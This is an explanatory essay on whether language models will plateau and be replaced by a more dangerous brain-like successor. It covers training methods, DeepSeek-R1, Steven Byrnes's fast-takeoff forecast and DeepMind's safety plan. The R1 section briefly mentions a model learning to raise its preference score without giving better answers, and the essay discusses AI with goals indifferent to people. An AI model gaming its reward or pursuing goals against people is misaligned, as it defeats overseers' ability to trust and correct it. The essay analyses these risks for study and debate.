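# Will language models stall and give way to a more dangerous kind of AI?

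## How language models are trained, and what the forecast claims

A large language model is a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human-made text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to behave as they want, which is called fine-tuning.

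Some researchers doubt that this method will lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. They forecast that a different kind of system will replace language models, that it will be harder to make safe, and that companies will build it anyway because it would be worth so much money. How plausible the forecast is depends partly on what "this method" covers, and developers have changed the method a good deal since 2024.

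### From predicting text to getting answers right

Pretraining starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens in order and, at each position, spreads its probability over all the tokens that could follow. The loss is a number that measures how badly it predicted, and training tries to make it small. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, give it as

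$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

Suppose that, given the first six words of "She put the kettle on the stove", the network assigns "stove" a probability of 0.5. Since "stove" is the actual next word, this position adds $-\ln 0.5$, about 0.69, to the loss. If the network had assigned it only 0.01, the position would have added 4.6. The training algorithm shifts $\theta$ slightly to make the actual word more probable, and does the same across the whole body of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens.

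Training a network to predict text teaches it to imitate writers in a fairly exact sense. If writers follow a given passage with "stove" half the time and "hob" a fifth of the time, the average loss is lowest when the network assigns them those same probabilities. Predicting a better continuation that nobody would write does not lower the loss. Imitating well can still take a lot of knowledge. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a conjecture by the researcher Samuel Bowman that predicting text happened to be a task of the right difficulty, so that a network could only do it well by learning many other things about the world.

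A network fresh from pretraining continues text, which is often unhelpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, traced the trouble to the objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts.
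2. The contractors ranked competing answers from the model. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. (Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, whether or not a person would have behaved that way.)

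The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This kind of training is called preference tuning. Step 1 is plain imitation. The other two steps teach the model to produce answers that people approve of, which may be better than what those people would have written, though human judgement is still the measure of success.

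The *original recipe* is pretraining followed by preference tuning, with little other reinforcement learning. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) calls it the "stable and proven recipe" that every laboratory was still using at the start of 2025. The next addition, already under way by then, was *checkable-reward training*, which is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each December, dates it to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024) called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name most papers now use.

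The simplest reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(o, y)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, $y$ its correct answer, $o$ everything the model writes in response, and $R$ the reward. In other words, $\mathcal{J}$ is the share of attempts that come out right. The pretraining loss sums over text that people wrote. This formula averages over text that the model itself wrote, and the only human contribution left in it is the question and its answer.

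*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case of reinforcement learning, in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model, without human demonstrations first. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the answers, and attempts earned a second reward for using the required format. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that question, so pretraining has to supply the first successes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds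 that the shortage of rewards is most severe in domains new to the model.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The DeepSeek team had suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, because a system that copies examples can do no better than them. The result is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the model had already learned from human mathematics in pretraining.

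R1-Zero was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek restored some of the human influence by adding a few thousand conversational worked examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and preference tuning in which an earlier DeepSeek model judged many of the answers. The language reward made performance slightly worse. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer exposure the model could learn to raise its score without giving better answers. So a released model of this type has learned from human writing, judges' preferences and checks on whether its answers are correct.

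### Four claims

The forecast breaks into four claims, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. Language models stop short of transformative AI.
2. A successor paradigm arrives, meaning another way of building AI that displaces language models as the main route to greater capability, and it does reach that level.
3. The successor is more dangerous than language models were.
4. People adopt it anyway.

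Someone who thinks each of the forecast's four claims is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think the whole forecast is about 41% likely. That figure is not an estimate of the risk from AI, because someone who rejects the first claim may still be very afraid of language models.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, complained in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that people conflate these claims. For example, the writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body could be, and he took this as more or less enough to dismiss the worry. Byrnes replied that if powerful agents need robot bodies, someone will build AIs with robot bodies, and the question of whether they are dangerous would remain. His other example, Sarah Constantin, agreed that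 artificial general intelligence would by default kill everyone, and doubted only that it would come soon and through larger language models. Both writers accept something close to the first claim, but they disagree about the danger.

| Position | Accepts | Rejects | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous successor | 1, 2, 3, 4 | nothing | The full forecast |
| Gradual change | none needed | 1 | Language models become transformative through further changes to their training |
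| Long wait | 1 | 2, for decades at least | A successor too distant to plan around |
| Safer successor | 1, 2 | 3 | A replacement that is easier to control |
| Restraint | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | A dangerous option that people decline to use |

The first claim also has a weaker version. Byrnes allows in a footnote that there may be several routes to transformative AI. In that case, language models might have got there eventually, and the claim requires only that progress in language models slow so much that something else gets there first.

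### A stall and a ceiling

People who expect language models to fall short may mean either that progress will stall or that the models have a ceiling. A *stall* is a marked slowing of progress in all areas. A *ceiling* is a limit on what a kind of system can ever do, though such systems can still improve rapidly at everything below the limit.

Byrnes's 2023 essay used the word "plateau", which blurred the distinction between ceasing to improve and lacking certain essential abilities. In June 2026 he added a note saying he regretted the word. He says he should have written that language models may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at others that are essential for transformative AI. He compares them to chess engines. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. Chess engines are still improving, but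 none is going to take over the world. Scores can still level off on a test that includes tasks the system can't do. If an exam were half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, chess engines would stay at 50% however strong their chess became.

The comparison with a chess engine shows that a system can keep improving and still have a ceiling on what it can do. A chess engine's narrowness is obvious from its design, but we can't tell in the same way whether language models have such a ceiling. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes people who build higher and higher but can't reach the moon, because that takes a rocket. Carlini used to see AI this way. He now objects that in the case of the moon, one can point to the physical laws involved. A claim that language models have a ceiling would need a comparable reason.

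Byrnes divides his fellow doubters into a theoretical camp, who think language models aren't built right for what transformative AI must do, and an empirical camp, who expect the world to run out of data or computing power first. The empirical camp predicts something close to a stall, so continued fast progress is evidence against its view. The same progress isn't evidence against the theoretical camp's view if it comes on tasks where that camp expects language models to improve. The theoretical view is therefore harder to refute, and it can be tested only if its holders name in advance the tasks they expect language models to fail.

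### Old recipe or new paradigm

The first claim, that language models stop short, depends heavily on whether "language models" includes those with heavy checkable-reward training. In 2023, a commenter on Byrnes's essay distinguished two positions. One is that the present set-up will never get there just by being made bigger. The other is that a network trained to predict text will never get there, but the same network trained with another objective might. Checkable-reward training is another objective, so the second position leaves open whether models trained that way could get there.

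Whether checkable-reward training is a new paradigm depends on how one defines the current one. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used "paradigm" for the theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide until they leave too many problems unsolved. Dhar, who applies the idea to AI, stresses that each paradigm has its exemplars, the model cases that shape how later researchers pose and solve problems. For the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, the exemplar was the hand-written rule, and for today's AI it is the large pretrained network. If that is right, checkable-reward training belongs to the existing paradigm, because developers apply it to a pretrained network. It is a break if the exemplar is instead learning from what people write and approve of.

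AI researchers use the word "paradigm" both ways. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes checkable-reward training as preference tuning with the same objective but the reward model replaced. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) calls the same change a "paradigm shift". Karpathy lists it among the year's "paradigm changes" and also describes it as a new stage added to the existing training stages.

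Part of the disagreement is about how large a role checkable-reward training plays. In *Tulu 3* it came last and did little, raising the smaller model's average score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the larger model's from 75.9 to 76.0. In R1-Zero it was the only training after pretraining, and the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 62 points. An average over many skills isn't comparable to a score on one competition, but the difference helps explain why one reader would call the method a finishing touch and another a new way of making AI. Practice has since moved closer to the second view. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that much of the development effort has shifted from pretraining to later training as the supply of fresh text runs low.

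The forecast's meaning depends on whether checkable-reward training counts as new or as part of the old recipe. If it is new, the first claim is about the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, and the successor has arguably arrived already, as some who expect gradual change maintain. Companies have also adopted it, since nearly every major laboratory now sells such models. But it has not reached transformative AI, so that half of the second claim remains open, as does the third claim, that the successor is more dangerous. If checkable-reward training is part of the old recipe, the first claim becomes the much bolder one that no amount of this training, on top of any amount of pretraining, will be enough. R1-Zero's jump at mathematics is then one more advance by the systems that are supposed to fall short, rather than a success for the successor.

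In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander thinks the useful question is "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" His landmarks on the way to current models include the transformer (2017), which is the network design nearly all of them use, preference tuning (2022), and reasoning at length before answering (2024). Some landmarks replaced the network and others changed how people trained or used it, so a forecast of "a new paradigm" could mean a larger or smaller change.

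Byrnes's use of "LLM" has changed. In 2023 he wrote, in comments under the essay, that language models had succeeded largely by giving up on reinforcement learning, and that preference tuning "doesn't count" because it is only a fine-tuning step. By June 2026 he took "LLM" to include ever more and better checkable-reward training, and he still expected such models to fall short. This broader use makes the forecast bolder. It also agrees with the second claim's definition of a successor, since checkable-reward training has not displaced language models. It fits the third claim less well. In the same 2023 comments, Byrnes said he was concerned because more reinforcement learning generally makes an AI less safe, and language models have had much more of it since.

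## The view that a more dangerous successor will replace language models

Steven Byrnes accepts all four of the forecast's claims. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he argued that doubts about language models are no reason to relax. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes how he expects the successor to arrive. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) He expects it to be brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to the human brain's. Almost as soon as anyone takes it seriously, he expects it to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field.

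### Why doubt about language models is no comfort

Byrnes points out that the case for worrying about AI is older than language models, and that most writing about it doesn't depend on them. Someone who doubts language models still needs a reason to think other designs are safer or very far off before feeling relieved.

He doubts both. In April 2023, he was fairly confident that transformative AI wouldn't arrive that year or the next, but he thought doubters should be less sure about later years. AI had changed enormously in the previous 10 or 20 years, and researchers could invent, refine and scale up a new technique in the next 10 or 20. He also said he would be slightly less worried about safety if he believed that larger language models were enough for transformative AI. He expects the successor to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks would shape its goals in a way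 that leaves it indifferent to people by default.

Byrnes's 2023 essay lists six forms that transformative AI might take, from scaled-up language models to systems outside deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. *Summaries of top forum posts 24th 30th April 2023* (2023), a weekly digest, groups them into three: a language model, something similar to or involving one, or a quite different algorithm. Byrnes gave language models little weight, "mainly for theoretical reasons". He also gave little weight to the category closest to them, but was more nervous about doing so because it is broad and must include many designs he had never thought of. He favoured a system outside deep learning, because the brain's networks aren't "deep" in the usual sense. He thought he might be the only full-time researcher on AI's existential risks who considered this possible.

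He worries about *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan how to get reward. Such a system could appear outside deep learning, within it, or even in the category next to language models, so a reader can reject the unusual design he favours and still share most of his worry.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. People do this. He suggests that if people were like the AI of 2025, we could each do some narrow parts of running a company, but we'd need angels to keep assigning us tasks and coordinating the project.

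Byrnes thinks people manage without angels because they have what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a fairly compact way of learning that lets them work out whatever they need. In his view, language models lack this core, and developers compensate with vast amounts of computing power and engineering. Suppose a company wants AI to do industrial design. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do the research needed to adapt it. People who expect language models to keep advancing think AIs will eventually do that research. Byrnes expects that neither people nor AIs will have to do it. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design just learns it. Similarly, a person given the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better at using it within a few hours.

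Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain fits in the genome, which is rather small. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the best simulations based on them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would yield a simulation that could do what people do. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

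The brain proves that some physical system can found companies and invent sciences, but not that language models can't, since different designs may have the same abilities. A small genome also doesn't make the brain's algorithm easy to find. A commenter who argued with Byrnes under the post pointed out that modern language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop. The commenter thought the brain looked far more complicated.

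Toy simulations are also weaker evidence than they seem that the algorithm is still undiscovered. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple learning algorithm inspired by the brain. By 1971 AI researchers had mostly abandoned that approach for hand-written rules. But today's language models are "perceptrons all the way down", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer about the search for alternatives. A sound idea can look like a toy until someone runs it on a large enough computer. Perhaps this is true of one of the existing theories of the cortex. Byrnes can rule this out only if brain-like AI needs little computing power, which is one of his own estimates.

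### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes expects the successor to look useless for most of its development and then to pass human ability quickly. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Training strengthened the choices that led to wins. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it always had a well-matched game to learn from. It never saw a human game, so nothing in its training made its progress stop at human level.

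Imitating human text gives a language model impressive abilities early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits the model to roughly what people already know. Brain-like AGI would instead have to start from nothing. It would learn from people as people learn from each other, which involves more than copying. Children who grow up without a grammatical language, for example, invent one, as the creators of Nicaraguan Sign Language did. The hard part would be getting such a system to human-level understanding. After that, he thinks, it could go further with more training and a trivial amount of extra research.

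AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing relative of AlphaZero, gives this some support. The commenter under Byrnes's post estimated from a published training curve that a version of it went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But the commenter also estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. And game-playing programs in general had taken many years to pass through the human range, because researchers were using worse algorithms during that time. A successor to language models could also go through a long series of worse versions.

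Board games are also unusually easy to learn from. Each game ends with a definite result, and a program can play itself as many times as it needs. Founding a company takes years, and it's often unclear which decision made it succeed. AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can go past human level without human examples when it has as much practice as it needs and definite results, but not whether it could do so without those advantages.

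### How little it would take

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. This comes from his views about what the brain computes. In 2023 he put the brain's rate of calculation below that of a single good card and its memory almost certainly below that of 1,000 cards. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so that would be $2 \times 10^{22}$. One card might need many months to do this, and he expects researchers to use something more like ten H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. If each manages $10^{15}$ operations a second, the training time is

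$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 23 days. Byrnes says "maybe a couple weeks", so his figures roughly agree with each other. But agreement among them doesn't make the starting guess about the brain any more secure. A person takes decades to reach adult ability, and fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks means going about 500 times as fast. He assumes a speed-up of at least 100 from faster chips, from many copies learning in parallel, and from cutting out human inefficiencies.

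Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the point where the new approach seems irrelevant and the point where it is superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect language models to reach superintelligence, has millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a simple core. Any obstacle to superintelligence that he can imagine would already have stopped the system from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it can do those things, developers can add neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies have learned. If they get stuck, they can search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for techniques the brain uses. In July 2026 he added that language models may have needed a long series of improvements because they rely so heavily on data and computing power, whereas brain-like AGI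 would not.

The gap is also small because Byrnes starts counting late. He calls an approach "relevant" once many people think it will soon lead to AGI, or use it for intellectual work, or once it does something visibly impressive. Language models have made it harder for a new approach to become relevant, because few people will pay for it until it can do something language models can't. He agrees that reaching that point takes a lot of work. So the 30 person-years cover only the last stretch of work, after people have noticed the approach.

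He expects that stretch to last between zero and two years because so little would be left to do. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. The resulting system would still have to learn some subjects. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

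He also expects little or no deployment before superintelligence, possibly not even inside the company that builds it. Cheap training means that developers don't need early revenue to pay for more chips, and engineers would do better to spend their time improving the model than preparing a product. Developers may also hold it back out of caution or to study it first. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like ours, though with better chips and cheap language models everywhere. The fourth claim, "People adopt it anyway", suggests customers who weigh the danger against the profit, but Byrnes's central scenario has no customers yet, so it's enough for one research group to keep going.

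He expects the successor to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025, but adds "who knows". He won't rule out 2030, because the field went from no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that involved building huge data centres and training many specialists. He also won't rule out 2050 or later, because some discoveries take a long time. Less than five years seems too soon to him, given where researchers are now. He argues that even a 25-year wait would justify urgent work, since people plan that far ahead for retirement and climate change.

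The estimates of little research, a short interval and no deployment all depend on a simple core that needs little computing power, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. If the core is complicated, or needs a data centre to get going, all three are wrong. Even then, the forecast could be right, because a successor that took ten years and a large industry to build could still be more dangerous than a language model.

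### Four objections

*Foom & Doom 1* answers four objections. One is that a much better kind of AI would be worth a fortune, so somebody should have found it already. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely turn up many years later than they could have, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also notes that mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, though the proof might still turn out to be elegant. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he asked why Judea Pearl's belief propagation, an algorithm for reasoning about probabilities, appeared in 1982 rather than 1962. Someone replied that it had little use before computers, and Byrnes answered that a 1960s mainframe could have run it.

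The suitcase is a poor comparison because few people were trying to improve suitcases, while billions of dollars are going into AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison in that respect, but nobody can say that a proof is simple before seeing it. Byrnes relies most on the cortex. Together, the examples and the cortex make it plausible that a good idea is still undiscovered, but they don't show that anyone will find it soon. Researchers could miss an idea for decades more after already missing it for decades, which fits the view that the wait will be long.

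Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival gets going. Byrnes doesn't think they ever will, whatever developers add to them, and he says he won't argue the point. He accepts that he might be wrong and that other people should plan for that. His reply gives people who expect language models to reach superintelligence no reason to change their minds, because it only restates the disagreement.

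Byrnes also disputes the idea that a successor would be "just" another kind of machine learning, and so nothing special to worry about. He argues that different methods can behave very differently. In a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, the transformer and an older network design, the LSTM, improved at different rates as computing power increased. Byrnes expects a far bigger change this time, both in ability for a given amount of computing power and in how hard the system is to make safe. He is right that methods can differ, but both designs in that comparison were learning to predict text, so the difference between them tells us little about whether a thousandfold saving in computing power is likely. A better argument for his view is that a system trained on the consequences of its actions might have different goals from one trained on human writing, however much or little computing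 power it saved.

Language models might invent the successor themselves, which would make the change part of the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes expects them to help only as much as search engines and programming libraries do. Even in 2025 this was a low estimate. In a poll of his own followers, which he reports in a footnote, they rated language models a bigger boon to programming than code editors. He also says it hardly matters who invents the new system if the danger comes afterwards. That defends the third claim, since a dangerous design is dangerous whoever thought of it, but not his picture of an unprepared world. If language models were good enough at research to invent the successor, many people would already be living with very capable AI, and safety researchers could be using it too. His reply therefore requires language models to stay mediocre at research, which again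 depends on whether they have a ceiling.

### The argument he keeps to himself

Byrnes thinks that language models have a ceiling, but in June 2026 he wrote that he had never published a full case for this and wasn't planning to, though parts of it appear in scattered posts and comments. He says that if his ideas are wrong, it's better not to spread them, and if they are right, publishing them might help someone build the successor sooner.

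This is a reasonable policy for someone with his beliefs, but nobody else can check an argument they haven't seen. The cortex supports the claim that a successor is possible, and AlphaZero is relevant to how fast it might improve, but neither shows that language models will stall. A reader who finds that claim unlikely has to find the whole forecast at least as unlikely. His track record can't substitute for the argument either. When a commenter asked in 2023 how well his view had predicted GPT-4, he said that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent".

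His published work gives some hints. He thinks that imitation cannot take an AI beyond existing human knowledge, and that dangerous ability requires reinforcement learning to have a more central role than it had in language models in 2023. Laboratories have since given it a much larger role, so the second hint is less useful than it was. He said in both 2023 and 2025 that we would find out soon. The clearest public test he offers is the company with $1 billion a year in revenue. That is a fair test of AGI but a bad early warning, because an AI that passed it would already be changing the world.

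### Who else holds the view

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, if asked, that important changes in method are possible, but then answer every other question as if none were coming.

Doubts about the current approach are easier to find among people who build AI. Transformer's article quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that scaling language models won't by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field is returning to an "age of research" after years of scaling. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. Demis Hassabis,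 who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. These remarks are relevant to the first two claims, but none of them suggests that the successor would be more dangerous, and LeCun and Silver are trying to build a successor. Byrnes complains that researchers in this line of work often describe it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability".

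Adam Marblestone, who co-founded the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, comes closer to the third claim. He told Transformer that an approach based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by first commercialising models trained on human writing. But he is less doubtful than Byrnes about what scaled-up language models can do. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, agrees with the narrower point that needing a new paradigm wouldn't put AGI too far away to worry about.

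Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before language models, is the hardest to classify. Byrnes's impression is that Yudkowsky is very confident that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that the AI will involve language models. If that impression is accurate, Yudkowsky accepts the danger without committing to the first claim. Byrnes says his own view is close to the older scenario associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that suddenly becomes superintelligent, but he disagrees about the cause. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that the jump comes mainly from AI getting good at improving AI. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do such research would already have the general competence that matters, so the critical step would have come earlier.

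## The view that language models lead there by gradual change

Most people who work on AI safety, as Byrnes himself says, expect language models to become transformative AI gradually, as developers keep changing how they train and use them. The fullest published defence of something close to this view is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the company's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is one of its 30 authors.

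In their plan, Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They argue for this in detail only up to 2030, though they expect it to hold for longer. Their reasons are partly practical. It is hard to reduce the risks of a technology without some idea of how it will work. They also think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers could add to existing systems at short notice.

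Byrnes had suggested a similar reason in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. His charitable explanation for why safety researchers talk almost entirely about language models was that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. A company can reasonably prepare for that scenario first without being sure it will happen.

### What DeepMind means by the current paradigm

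Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas:

1. It is important to scale up computing power and data.
2. Learning and search turn that computing power and data into abilities. (Search means trying out many possible moves or answers to find a good one.)
3. New algorithms matter because they make learning and search more efficient.

Their examples include large language models and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program from 2016, which combined a trained network with a search through possible moves. They also count the tools that language models use and the agents that developers build from these models. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program.

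They consider two ways their assumption could be false. Progress might slow almost to a stop before AI can cause severe harm, or another paradigm might replace the current one. They make three claims in response to each possibility.

### The case that progress will continue

The first claim is that growth in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms has driven AI's progress so far. The best-known evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power. The relationship is a power law,

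$$L = aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in $C$ therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. Kaplan's team found trends of this kind across six orders of magnitude. Later work found that average scores on tests of ability are also fairly predictable from computing power.

Better algorithms have added to this. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

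Their second claim is that all this growth could plausibly continue for five more years. The computing power in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s, when their numbers doubled each year. Sevilla and colleagues examined in 2024 whether electricity, chips, data or the time it takes to pass data through a network would stop this growth before 2030. They concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, was feasible. It would need data centres drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers might still pay, because wages make up more than half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do people's work would be worth a great deal.

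If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every eight months, the combined gain each year is

$$4 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 11.3$$

After five years, developers would be able to do what would have taken about 185,000 times as much computing power with the original algorithms.

The third claim is that this growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable. Shah and colleagues are less sure of this one. They argue that growth has made AI more capable for a long time and that it would be surprising if it stopped doing so, though they say it could.

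This is good evidence against a stall but much weaker evidence against a ceiling, because the loss could keep falling even if some essential ability never came from predicting text. An average test score could also keep rising while the model failed every task that required the missing ability. Carlini sees no sign of language models slowing down, but thinks people should have wide margins of error because something could still turn out to be harder than expected.

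Shah and colleagues argue separately against a ceiling at human level. They looked for a principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the best people, and found none. They also list tasks at which AI is already superhuman, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. But the systems behind these results weren't language models, and Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, as a model for the successor to language models. Both sides can cite such programs because DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm is broad enough to include them.

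### The case against a rival taking over

The fourth claim is that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise. The cost of training the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. Companies have made long-term data-centre commitments that are expensive to change, and have created huge demand for people with the relevant skills. In 2023, AI-related courses on the teaching website Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments.

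The fifth claim is that companies have less reason to invest in alternatives while the current paradigm is still making progress. Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off, and a successful one might make existing data centres less valuable. Shah and colleagues also give a counterargument, that a cheaper approach becomes more attractive if the leading systems keep getting exponentially more expensive. The counterargument is serious because growth of 2.4 times a year for eight years multiplies the cost by about 1,100. They still expect the vast majority of research money to go to the current paradigm.

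So far, this is compatible with the investment in alternatives. That investment is in the billions of dollars, according to the headline of Transformer's article on it, whereas a single training run on the scale that Sevilla's team considered would cost hundreds of billions. But an alternative that is cheap to develop wouldn't need most of the money. Byrnes guesses that the successor he expects could be trained and run on a single consumer gaming card, and that it would need perhaps 30 person-years of research at most once people start to take it seriously. A head start in funding would do little to stop that. The existing data centres might even help, because he expects the successor to run on similar chips.

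The sixth claim is that no mature alternative is close to the current paradigm in promise or speed of progress. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, learn from experience, but they need a lot of it. Transformer reports that they have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. That is hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and the system still can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an article. Researchers would like a system that learns from far less experience, but nobody has shown one that does this across many kinds of task.

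If a rival had to improve gradually in public for years, as language models did, the lack of a promising one would be good evidence that none will arrive soon. But Byrnes expects the successor to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so he too would expect to see no promising rival yet. The sixth claim therefore does little to settle their disagreement, though it does mean that nothing researchers have built so far supports his forecast. Shah and colleagues admit that their argument isn't decisive, because science has had many paradigm shifts and they can't know about everything AI researchers are working on.

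### Whether Byrnes's successor would count as a shift

The paper gives two examples of a real paradigm shift, neither of which resembles what Byrnes expects. One is a return to systems that make minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. The other is mind uploading, which means copying people's brains into computers.

We can test DeepMind's definition on the designs that Byrnes considers. A larger language model is within the paradigm, with or without tools or more reinforcement learning. A different kind of deep-learning system that learns how the world works and plans how to get reward would also be within it, because planning is a form of search. Byrnes's favourite candidate is a brain-like system outside deep learning, which would still learn and plan. It would also use computing power more efficiently, as new algorithms do under the definition's third idea.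 Scaling would still matter even if such a system could train on a single gaming card, because Byrnes expects developers to scale it up afterwards by adding neurons and running many copies.

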